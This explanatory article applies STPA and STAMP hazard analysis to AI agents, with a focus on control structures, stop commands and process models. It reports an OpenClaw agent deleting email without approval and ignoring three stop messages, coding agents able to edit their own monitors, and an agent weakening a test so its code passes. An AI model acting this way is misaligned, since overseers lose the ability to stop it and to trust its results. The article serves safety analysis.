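# STPA and STAMP for Governing Autonomous AI Agents

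## Accidents as failures of control: STAMP and STPA

The System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system, whether or not any part of the system has failed. Engineers use the accompanying hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to work out in advance which commands could put a system into a dangerous state, and what could lead a person or a program to give them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she says STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less so in chemical plants and refineries.

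Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps by using tools. The model itself only produces output, mostly text. Software called the harness connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out the actions the model requests. When a coding agent fixes a bug, for example, the model requests a file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then requests a change, and the harness makes it and runs the tests. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it. The model and harness can both work as intended and still delete something that people needed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to coding agents at a generic AI company because danger can arise from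 interactions among the agent, the people who review its code, the monitoring and the company's policies, as well as inside the model.

### A reactor in which nothing broke

An accident that Leveson takes from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz illustrates the idea behind STAMP. At a batch chemical reactor in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser, which drew off the heat of the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant.

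One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and froze the settings. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only started to raise the flow of water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The low oil level did not affect the chemical reaction. The computer, the valves and the alarm all met their specifications, and the relief valve opened as designed, so better components would not have prevented the release. The plant lacked a rule that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor, which would require the software to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Nobody had given the programmers that rule. They had been told to change nothing during a fault, which seems prudent but can be unsafe, depending on what the reactor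 is doing when the fault occurs.

Leveson argues from cases like this that safety is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to the whole system and appears only when the parts interact. In her example, an engineer can test a single valve to establish its reliability, which is the probability that it will behave as specified over a given time under given conditions. But the engineer cannot tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it sits in, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another.

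Leveson thinks software makes such accidents more common for two reasons. First, the strength of metal and the number of moving parts a mechanism can have limit what designers of machinery can build, while a program can grow until nobody understands how it will behave under all conditions. Second, software does not wear out. It causes harm when it does what its developers intended in a situation they had not thought about, so she traces most software-related losses to errors in the requirements and few to errors in implementing them.

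### Fault trees and failure modes

Two older methods, both still in general use, look for broken parts. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts with one unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, joined by "and" and "or". In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and follows the effects forward. Both methods can produce numerical estimates. For example, if a pump and its backup each fail once in a thousand demands, and do so independently, both will fail together once in a million. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this arithmetic is valid only if the parts operate independently, each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system, and no feedback loops run between them. These assumptions fit much electromechanical equipment well enough,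 but not the reactor. An analyst could write "water low while catalyst is present" into a fault tree, but searching for failures doesn't prompt them to do so. Analysts tend instead to add a box labelled "Software Fails", which Leveson calls useless and misleading.

Protection against failure can also add new dangers. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software, so that an error in one would not crash the aircraft. Every software problem found in flight testing was in the extra program that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

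STAMP still treats component failures, such as a cracked pipe or a dead sensor, as possible causes of accidents, but it also includes design errors, wrong requirements, confused operators and poor management. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the older methods before choosing STPA and two related methods for AI agents. They set fault trees aside because these presuppose an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control over an agent may never have. They judged FMEA less suited to risks that emerge from the way components interact. They also considered numerical risk models but had no data for them, since no catastrophic loss of control has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate. STPA by itself does not give the probability of a loss, so a company with a long list of findings has to rank them on other grounds, such as the severity of the losses each finding leads to.

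### What counts as control

Leveson and Thomas use "control" for any influence that keeps a system within limits. Examples include an interlock that stops a machine when its door opens, a backup pump, a maintenance schedule, a training course, a government regulation, an insurance premium, the threat of a lawsuit, and the culture of a workplace. In the reactor accident, the software was one control among several. The review of its requirements was another, and the freezing rule passed that review.

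In AI safety, "AI control" has a narrower meaning. It refers to safeguards around a model that its developer does not trust, which should limit the harm even if the model works against the people who run it. Carlucci and colleagues draw on that work for some of the measures they assume an AI company has in place, including automated monitoring of agents, human review of code before it joins the company's codebase, and restricted environments for running commands. In STAMP, all of these are controls, as are the company's release policy and the law that binds the company. Control of a model can be inadequate even if the model is neither hostile nor mistaken.

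A party can also have control in this wide sense without always being obeyed. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but a pilot may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. When an analyst draws an arrow from one party to another, it means that the first can send commands to the second. The analyst still has to determine whether the first will send them in time and whether the second will follow them.

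### The control loop

A household thermostat has every element of the control loop that STAMP analysts look for. The controlled process is the air in the room. The controller is the unit on the wall, and its goal is the temperature set on the dial, say 20 °C. The sensor is a thermometer inside the unit, and its reading is the feedback. The unit uses this feedback to update its process model, which is a controller's representation of the process it controls and of its surroundings. A thermostat's process model may be a single number, the current temperature. The control algorithm is how the controller gets from its process model and goal to a decision. Here it is a rule to switch the heating on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. The resulting command is the control action. The actuator, a relay that starts and stops the boiler, carries out the command. When the boiler starts, the air warms,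 the thermometer registers the change, and the loop repeats.

For this to work, a controller must meet four conditions, which Leveson takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. It needs a goal, some means of affecting the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out what state the process is in. Any of these can be missing or defective while the rest of the equipment works. If a lamp is under the thermometer, the process model may hold 21 °C while the far side of the room is at 15 °C, and the algorithm, though working correctly, will keep the heating off. If an installer has set the thresholds too low, the room will be too cold even when the model is accurate. If the relay sticks, the right command has no effect. An open window is a disturbance that the boiler may be too weak to overcome, and a thermometer that responds slowly will leave the heating on long after the room is warm.

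Leveson and Thomas often call a controller's process model its "beliefs". In a program, these are stored values. A person's process model is usually called a "mental model", and it can be wrong in the same ways. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) teaches the control loop using the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, which resulted from a wrong process model. The lander's legs carried sensitive sensors to detect touchdown, and these produced a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. This effect was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. Because of this signal, the computer registered the spacecraft as landed and shut off the descent engines. That command would have been correct after landing, but the spacecraft was still about 40 metres above the surface.

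Control loops can also form a hierarchy. The thermostat is the controller of the room, but it is also a controlled process of the person who turns the dial. That person needs models of both the room and the thermostat. Someone who turns the dial to 30 °C so that the room will reach 20 °C sooner has a wrong model of the thermostat, which only switches the boiler on or off and cannot make it burn hotter. A landlord may set a heating policy for that person, and a housing regulator may oversee the landlord. Leveson's general diagram for an industry extends from operators through managers and company leadership to regulators, courts and the legislature, with one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it.

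### The four steps of STPA

STPA turns this view of accidents into a procedure, which Leveson and Thomas divide into four steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying loss scenarios. The reactor can illustrate these steps, as if someone had analysed it before the accident.

*Purpose.* The analysts first ask the stakeholders which outcomes they cannot accept. These outcomes are called losses, and they can include death or injury, pollution, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a ruined reputation. For the reactor, the losses would include injury to people and damage to the environment. The analysts then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions around it. One hazard for the reactor is an uncontrolled release of chemicals.

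The distinction between hazard and loss matters because designers control only some of the conditions that lead to a loss. The plant's engineers can control whether it releases anything, but whether a release harms anyone depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, which they can't control. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" qualifies, but "aircraft in flight" does not, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft need to fly. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving individual components out of it, because analysts who list a faulty valve as a hazard will focus on valves before they have considered anything else.

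The analysts then derive a safety constraint from each hazard, which is a condition the system must meet to prevent or contain that hazard. Often they can simply negate the hazard, as in "the plant must not release chemicals in an uncontrolled way." A further constraint applies if prevention fails, requiring the plant to detect a release and limit the harm. Neither constraint prescribes a device, because choosing one this early could rule out a better solution.

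*Control structure.* The analysts draw the controllers and controlled processes as a hierarchy, with control actions going down and feedback going up. For the reactor, the hierarchy would run from managers at the top, through operators and then the computer, to the flows of catalyst and water. The drawing shows functions and omits wiring and pipework. STPA can begin before a detailed design exists because the drawing can start with a few boxes and grow with the design. Sometimes drawing the structure is enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller that must make a decision without information about it, or two controllers that can send the same machine opposite commands.

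*Unsafe control actions.* For each control action, the analysts identify the contexts in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard. Each such case is an unsafe control action. The context matters most, since engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous. For example, "The computer does not raise the flow of cooling water after catalyst has entered the reactor" is an unsafe control action, although holding the flow steady is usually harmless. Reversing the statement gives a software requirement that the computer must raise the flow after catalyst has entered the reactor.

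Analysts must record such an entry even when a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard fails or is not enough. The reactor had a relief valve, and someone might have argued that it made a cooling error tolerable. In the actual accident, the valve worked, but it released the chemicals when it opened.

*Loss scenarios.* The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of why an unsafe control action occurs or why a correct one has no effect. In one scenario for the reactor, a fault signal arrives just after the catalyst has been added, and the control algorithm requires the computer to freeze all settings, so the water flow stays low. In another, the computer commands more water but the valve sticks. Loss scenarios therefore include the component failures considered by older methods, as one kind of cause among others. Analysts use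 the scenarios to derive new requirements, design changes, tests, and warning signs to watch for once the system is running.

STPA's steps have a fixed order, but analysts can return to earlier ones. For example, an unsafe control action that matches no listed hazard is a sign that the list is incomplete. The steps also require judgement. Analysts must decide where the system ends, which losses count and who qualifies as a controller, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. Because analysts trace each scenario back to a loss in writing, an outsider can at least see where two analyses differ.

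### Origins and standards

STAMP, the theory behind STPA, draws on systems theory, which took shape in engineering after the Second World War and was first used there in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Leveson's 2004 paper combined systems theory with the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had modelled accidents as the product of a whole hierarchy from legislators down to operators. Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung used control concepts for the upper, social levels of their model and described events at each level as chains. Leveson extended the control concepts to machinery and software, and gave the development of a system as much attention as its operation. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out STAMP in full. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, is for people who want to carry out an analysis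 and have little interest in the theory. Investigators apply STAMP to past accidents with a related method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST).

Standards bodies in several industries have taken up STPA. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists, among others, ISO/PAS 21448 on the safety of automated functions in cars, RTCA DO-356A on the cybersecurity of aircraft, IEC 63187 on defence systems, and guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute on digital controls in nuclear plants. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also ran a joint study of STPA's use in aviation safety and certification with specialists from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA.

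The documents that matter most for a new field come from SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft. SAE first published its guide J3187 in February 2022, for the car industry. The May 2023 revision, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), extended the guide to any industry. J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), followed on 25 March 2025. Vernacchia (2025), who chairs the SAE task force on STPA, describes it in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* as the first STPA standard written by practitioners for any industry, and reports that it took five years and involved contributors from more than 47 companies. J3307 specifies what an analysis must contain, including the documents required for each part of each step, and J3187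 gives advice on how to do the work. A government can require STPA in a contract and use J3307 to check that the supplier has carried it out.

J3307 also covers systems with no physical process. SAE International's example is the engineering behind Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map made of data. Much of what an AI agent acts on, such as code, databases and user accounts, is also data. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI to compare their results with. They note that even IEC 63187, one of the more modern frameworks, is not thought to meet the full difficulty of managing such systems.

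## Who controls what around an AI agent

The second step of STPA is to draw the control structure. For an AI agent, the analyst has to decide where the system ends and whether the model and its harness count as one controller or two. The analyst also has to work out which of people's commands to the agent would take effect even if it carried on with its task.

### Drawing the structure

Suppose a personal agent runs on its owner's home computer, sorts her email, and takes instructions by chat from her phone. The analyst first sets the system's boundary. Carlucci and colleagues draw it around everything the stakeholders have some control over, and treat the rest as the environment. For the owner, the system includes her computer, the agent's settings and the permissions she has granted on her email account. The people who write to her are outside it. The company that trained the model is also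 outside, because she can switch to another model but cannot retrain this one. An analyst working for that company would draw the boundary elsewhere. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who adapted STPA to systems that use machine learning in *From Silos to Systems*, advise analysts to also consider how much they know about each part and what the analysis is for when they set the boundary.

Next, the analyst lists the controllers, which are the owner, the agent and the mail service. The mail service counts because it accepts or refuses each request according to the agent's credential, a digital key that identifies the agent and carries its permissions. The analyst then gives each controller a responsibility, a short statement of what it must ensure. The owner must decide which messages the agent may delete, and stop the agent if it malfunctions. The agent must suggest deletions and carry out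 only those the owner approves. The mail service must refuse anything the credential does not allow.

Writing down the responsibilities before drawing any arrows can reveal a duty that nobody has. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes such a gap. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, the system grants permission for one operation at a time, and the harm comes from many operations combined. A record might show 47 approvals without showing where the sequence leads. In the email example, the mail service checks whether the agent may delete a message, but no controller checks whether it should delete two thousand in a row.

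The analyst then draws control actions as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. The owner can instruct the agent, approve its suggestions, change its permissions or end the program. The agent can search for, archive and delete messages. For feedback, the mail service returns search results to the agent, and the agent reports to the owner in the chat. The owner can also open the inbox herself, which gives her one source of feedback that does not pass through the agent.

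In Rismani and colleagues' guideline, horizontal arrows represent information that does not constrain its recipient. Incoming email is in this category because its senders have no authority over the agent. If the agent follows an instruction in an email, the sender has gained a control action that the control structure does not give them.

### The agent's double role

In this drawing, the agent sits between its owner and the mailbox. It is a controlled process that the owner instructs and watches, and also a controller of the mailbox, with a goal, a process model of what the inbox contains, and commands of its own. When it deletes a message, it issues a control action to the mailbox, and the owner has to notice and judge that behaviour. If the deletion was wrong, the analyst therefore has to explain both why the agent issued the command and why the owner did not prevent it.

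Carlucci and colleagues model the coding agent differently in two parts of the same study. In their STPA analysis, the agent is one of three controllers. They also applied a companion method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. That analysis has fifteen controllers, and the agent appears only as a controlled process, in three settings: ordinary coding, autonomous runs that last hours or days, and research in which parallel agents share their findings. The STECA model suits a study of who has authority over the agent, but an analyst who used it alone could not derive the agent's own unsafe commands, because it does not treat the agent as a controller.

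A component's role can also depend on the rules around it. One system that Rismani and colleagues studied warns doctors that an infant may be developing sepsis. If doctors are free to disregard the warning, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software constrains what they do, so the analyst should draw it as a controller of the doctors. Because the same software can have either role, the analyst has to find out how people at the hospital actually use it.

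Coding agents raise a further difficulty because control in a hierarchy is supposed to run downwards. At the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, internal agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and have the technical means to try to change them. An agent that can edit the software of the monitor above it has a control action pointing up the hierarchy. The analyst should include this action in the diagram even if nobody intended the agent to use it, because the monitor can no longer count as an independent check.

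### Model and harness: one box or two

The model only produces text. The harness runs the tools that the model calls and assembles the text that the model receives, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

An analyst who draws one box labelled "agent" treats the harness as the agent's actuator and sensor, like the relay and thermometer in a thermostat. This is adequate if the harness carries out every request. But many harnesses also block some commands, hold others until a person approves them, or end a run. A harness that makes such decisions is a controller with its own process model and control algorithm, so it needs a separate box. The harness then partly controls the AI model, since it determines what information the model receives and which of the model's requests take effect.

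OpenClaw, a personal agent that people instruct through chat apps, has a harness of this kind. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes a program called the Gateway, which handles some user commands itself and strips others out of a message before the model sees it. A user typing into one chat window therefore addresses two controllers, and the wording of the message determines which one acts on it.

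If the diagram shows the model and the harness as separate boxes instead of a single agent, an analyst who sees that the agent did not follow an instruction can ask whether the harness passed it on, and whether the model received it and did something else. These failures need different remedies, possibly from different people, because one company may have trained the model while other developers wrote the harness. Two boxes make the diagram more crowded, so it is reasonable to start with one and split it once a loss scenario depends on what happens inside.

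### Three controllers above a codebase

Carlucci and colleagues used one box for the agent in their diagram. They drew the system boundary around a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The company's codebase, the main controlled process, is at the bottom. The three controllers above it are the coding agent, a software engineer who uses the agent, and the company's safety and security oversight. Together they have seven control actions.

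| Controller | Control action | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Kill instance | Ends a running copy of the agent |
| Safety and security oversight | Replace output | Substitutes a response from a trusted model |
| Software engineer | Kill instance | Ends a running copy of the agent |
| Software engineer | Chat commands | Instructs or corrects the agent in conversation |
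| Software engineer | Change permissions | Widens or narrows what the agent can do |
| Coding agent | Write code | Produces changes to the codebase |
| Coding agent | Execute shell commands | Runs text commands on a computer's operating system |

Even a drawing this small can be useful. It shows, for example, that both the engineer and the oversight function can kill an instance, so each may assume the other will do it. The researchers include this diffusion of responsibility among their loss scenarios.

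They kept the drawing coarse on purpose, because a full model of monitoring, code review and access control would have been too dense for an exploratory study. Their STECA analysis lists fifteen controllers, which gives an idea of how much the three boxes leave out. Six are people or teams: the code reviewer, the person who approves unusual commands, a small audit team, the incident responders, an executive safety officer, and employees who report concerns. Four are infrastructure that controls access to sensitive resources, restricts the commands an agent can run, tests code changes, and confines the agent to a limited environment. The other five are AI systems. One can block individual actions during autonomous runs, one watches sessions, one filters the resulting alerts, one reviews code, and one searches old records of agent activity.

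In the coarse drawing, an alert passes from the agent to "oversight" along one arrow. In the longer list, an AI monitor raises the alert, an AI filter discards most alerts, and the audit team reviews a minority of the rest. An alert can be lost at any of these points, and an analyst with only the coarse drawing would have nowhere to record the loss. The single "oversight" box also suggests that people are watching the agent, although software does much of the watching.

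The seven control actions also do not include approving or rejecting a code change, even though the researchers assume human code review as one of the safeguards and list code getting in without effective independent checks as a hazard. An analyst using this structure at a real company would need to add a reviewer who approves or rejects changes, along with the feedback on which the reviewer bases the decision.

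### Requests and enforced actions

The engineer's chat commands and kill command are both directed at the agent, but only the kill command is enforced. A chat message that says "stop" is a request, which succeeds only if the harness delivers it and the model puts it ahead of the task and stops asking for tools. The kill command makes the operating system end the process, whatever the model produces. Revoking a credential is also enforced, because the mail service or database then refuses the agent's requests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* similarly argues that, in national security and critical infrastructure, an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools.

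A case from February 2026 shows the difference. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* identifies Summer Yue as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. She had the agent OpenClaw running on a Mac mini and asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to save space, and the agent lost her instruction to wait and began deleting email.

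Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and gives the times of the messages in her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing deletion commands. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. Her account therefore supports the central claim in later retellings, that three requests to stop failed and an enforced action worked.

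The reason the requests failed is less clear. Compaction would explain why the deletions began, but Yue sent the stop messages after they had begun. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases and aborts the run if the whole message matches one of them. Release notes for a version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's posts, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention her case, but the harness probably treated both phrases as ordinary text when she sent them.

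OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of Yue's stop messages as phrases that abort a run. The same words can therefore be a request to the model in one version of the software and an enforced stop in the next, with no visible difference in the chat window. A message must still match a listed phrase exactly. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so by default the harness would pass it to the model as guidance for the current run. Users can change a setting so that any new message aborts the run.

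Enforced actions can also fail, and Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways this can happen in their loss scenarios. An engineer may remove a permission while the agent still holds a credential issued under it. A shutdown procedure may wait for the program to finish its current task, so an unresponsive program can delay its own termination. Programs the agent started may keep running after the agent has ended. OpenClaw's instructions for stopping such programs are to ask the agent to run a command that ends them, so this step is again a request rather than an enforced action. An abrupt stop can also do damage, for example if it comes between deleting an old file and writing its replacement.

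For each arrow pointing at the agent, an analyst should therefore record who can send the command, from where, and what has to work for it to take effect. Yue could send requests from her phone, but she had to be at the computer to end the processes. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account is another enforced action, and an owner may be able to do it from a different device.

Homeland Security Newswire recommends that an organisation run a "stand-down drill" before giving an agent access to its systems. The organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it is no longer doing anything and can no longer reach those systems. It should repeat the drill with agents working as a team. An agent's assurance that it has stopped is not enough to pass. OpenClaw's agent apologised to Yue and promised that it would not happen again, but the promise was only text from the model and added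 no enforced way to stop the agent.

### The structure that produces the agent

The change to the list of stop phrases belongs to the development hierarchy, which STAMP analysts draw separately from the operating hierarchy. There, OpenClaw's maintainers are controllers, the harness is a controlled process, each new release is a control action, and users' reports of problems are feedback. The company that trains the model has its own development hierarchy, where training shapes how much weight the model gives to a request to stop. Yue could not control either hierarchy while the agent was deleting her email.

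Rismani and colleagues did much of the early work on applying STPA to how AI systems are made. Their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), was first posted in 2024. It covers the data, model training, integration into a product, and use. They based it on three case studies chosen to span different kinds of machine learning and degrees of human involvement.

| Case | Sources of information | Losses |
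|---|---|---|
| A linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns clinicians of sepsis in pre-term infants | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published article | Death or injury, time, the physician's reputation, privacy |
| A system in Canada that learns by trial and reward to set insulin doses, with no person approving each dose | Monthly meetings over eight months with two researchers | Death or injury, quality of life, efficiency, money |
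| Text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |

In one adaptation, the researchers sort losses into those that affect safety in the traditional sense, performance, and people's social interests, such as privacy or creative work. This mostly changes the emphasis, since Leveson and Thomas already let stakeholders count any outcome they find unacceptable as a loss, but it prompts analysts to consider harms they might otherwise leave to a separate ethics review.

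A larger change is that the researchers drew boundaries around activities, such as collecting data, developing the model, and producing and publishing a storyboard, rather than around the model alone. Developers had told them that they could choose data and designs but could see little of what a model had learned and had little control over it. A boundary around the model alone would therefore have contained few places where anyone could intervene. The researchers used three boundaries for each system, which gave nine control diagrams. The diagrams include datasets, models and the filters that block harmful images, as well as teams and managers.

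In one diagram for the image models, an analyst responsible for the ethical use of AI gives safety requirements for the training data to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. No feedback runs from the data scientists back to the analyst, who may not learn whether the dataset meets the requirements. The researchers suggest that the company may need a formal approval step for data quality. The diagram is useful because testing the finished model could reveal that some of its images are harmful, but would not show that this feedback is missing.

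The later steps of STPA needed less adaptation. The four types of unsafe control action still applied, though whether an action was unsafe often depended more on how people organised and used the system than on exact timing. The researchers kept the usual loss scenarios and added one in which the system's capabilities change, through retraining, an update or wider use, and the safeguards do not keep up.

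The evidence for PHASE is limited. The lead author carried out all three analyses, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and had co-authors review the results. The team also piloted the guideline with students in a graduate course. The researchers acknowledge that three cases can't represent the whole field, and that control and feedback arrows are a poor way to describe people who make decisions together. None of the cases involves an AI agent. The insulin system comes closest because it acts without approval, but it can only set a dose, while an agent with a shell can issue almost any command its permissions allow.

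The development and operating structures also overlap for the coding agents that Carlucci and colleagues describe. Such an agent can change its developer's codebase and may have access to the software that trains and evaluates it. Code it writes today may help produce its successor, so an analyst who draws the two structures separately would need an arrow from the agent in the operating structure to the training process in the development structure.

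## What the agent and its overseers believe about the system

A controller can follow its rules exactly and still issue a dangerous command if its process model is wrong, as the Mars Polar Lander's computer did. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of an automatic brake that should slow an aircraft after landing. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero. The brake controller may then register the aircraft as stopped and withhold braking while the aircraft is still rolling. The signal is correct, and it makes sense not to brake a stationary aircraft, but the controller is wrong to infer from a wheel speed of zero that the aircraft has stopped.

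When analysts record an unsafe control action, they describe the actual state of the system and leave the controller's beliefs for the loss scenario. Here, the unsafe control action is that the controller does not brake during the landing roll, and the false belief is part of the explanation. The analyst must also explain the belief. The controller may have received wrong information, misread or ignored correct information, or received it too late, or the design may not provide the information. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", because a designer cannot build a safeguard without knowing why the model was flawed.

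The same reasoning helps at the design stage. For each responsibility, the analyst asks what the controller must know to meet it and where that knowledge will come from. An email agent that may delete only approved messages must know which ones its owner has approved. If her approval is recorded only in the conversation, the agent can lose it when the harness shortens the conversation.

### What serves as an agent's process model

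*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the understanding it has gained from training. This definition leaves out information an agent receives after training, such as its user's instructions. By Summer Yue's account, her email agent began deleting messages after it lost her instruction to wait, although its training had not changed. An analyst should therefore include in the process model everything that can inform the agent's next command.

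| Part | What it supplies | How it becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | General knowledge, such as how a mail service works | The world changes after training ends |
| System prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent) | The agent's role, its rules and facts about its setting | Nobody revises it when the tools, tasks or model change |
| Context window (the limited text the model can take in at once) | The task, the conversation and recent results | Older material drops out or shrinks to a summary |
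| Stored memory (notes the harness keeps for later sessions) | Past decisions and preferences | A note remains after the facts have changed |
| Tool outputs | The state of a file or mailbox when the agent looked | Someone changes the file or mailbox afterwards |

Two of the loss scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues list involve information that was once correct. In one, the controller acts on an outdated snapshot. For example, an agent might read a file and then overwrite a change that a colleague has made since. In the other, the controller has accurate information that applies to a different situation, such as instructions for another version of the same software.

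Conventional software has similar problems. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, starts up with values for an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in the air. Similarly, an agent that begins a new session with month-old notes may start with wrong information about the system. Flight software may also treat a part as having moved because it sent the command, and an agent can make the same mistake if a tool fails without returning an error.

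A flight computer stores its process model in variables that programmers have named, so an engineer can list them, log them, and test whether "landed" could ever be true in mid-air. An agent's logs can preserve every word that went into its language model, so an engineer can check whether an instruction was present. But the logs do not show what the model inferred from the instruction or how much weight it gave it, because that depends on a vast number of unlabeled learned values. The table above therefore lists the sources of an agent's process model, which an analyst can inspect, rather than the process model itself, which an analyst can only infer.

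### A control algorithm that nobody wrote

A control algorithm chooses control actions and keeps the process model up to date. Leveson and Thomas note that separating these functions may make software easier to verify, but a language model does both in the same computation. There is also no written rule to compare the model with. The developer chooses the training data and what to reward, and the model's way of making decisions results from that training.

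An agent can have accurate information and still act unsafely. Carlucci and colleagues describe a learned bias towards completing tasks, which could lead an agent to keep writing code after the engineer has told it to stop. Repeating the instruction might not help, because the agent may already have registered it.

The algorithm's output also varies between runs. *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on monitoring agents by predicting their behaviour, represents an agent and its environment as a stochastic transition system. Each action takes the system from one state to the next, and because chance plays a part, two runs from the same starting state can diverge. Testing can therefore miss rare unsafe commands. If an agent issues an unsafe command in one run in a hundred, and the runs are independent, someone who tests it 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing the command.

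Carlucci and colleagues encountered this variability when they applied a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause an accident. FRAM assumes that technology varies little from one use to the next, and they had to drop that assumption for agents.

A new model version can change the control algorithm overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model for hazard analysis, treating the model as one controller alongside others such as the validation software and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, two outputs silently attributed to different model versions, and governing rules that changed between runs. In each case, someone reviewing the output later might not know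 which control algorithm had produced it.

Hidden updates also occur in aviation, where manufacturers can change the software on some aircraft over the internet without the pilot's involvement. But engineers can compare two versions of conventional code line by line, whereas comparing the learned parameters of two AI models would not tell them which decisions will differ. They therefore have to repeat their tests on the new version.

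### What overseers take to be true of the agent

An engineer who supervises an agent has a process model of what the agent can do, what it tends to do, and when it needs checking. Part of this process model comes from evaluations, which test the AI model's abilities and behaviour, and from the system card, where the developer reports the results and the AI model's known limits. The rest comes from working with the agent.

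Programs that oversee agents also have process models. Carlucci and colleagues describe one kind of AI monitor that sees a model's response but not the prompt, and so has a narrower process model than a monitor that sees both. It may be unable to tell whether the user asked for a folder to be deleted when it sees the command to delete it.

When a system has nearly always behaved one way, an overseer may wrongly assume it will do so again. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, the pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as they always did. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots applied high engine power to stop sooner, but this accelerated the aircraft, and it hit a highway embankment. Carlucci and colleagues include a similar scenario for agents, in which an overseer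 has seen so much good work that they stop scrutinising it. Agents can also be nondeterministic and can behave differently only in a few special cases, and Leveson and Thomas say that automation with either property easily confuses people.

An overseer who watches closely can also miss a harm that is not on their list. For example, a team looking for leaked secrets and malicious code may see an agent weaken a test so that its own code passes, but not recognize this as a harm because it fits neither category. Overseers can also miss a harm by measuring the wrong thing. A high share of passed tests suggests that the code works, but an overseer who takes it as evidence that the code is secure has a false process model, even though the data is accurate.

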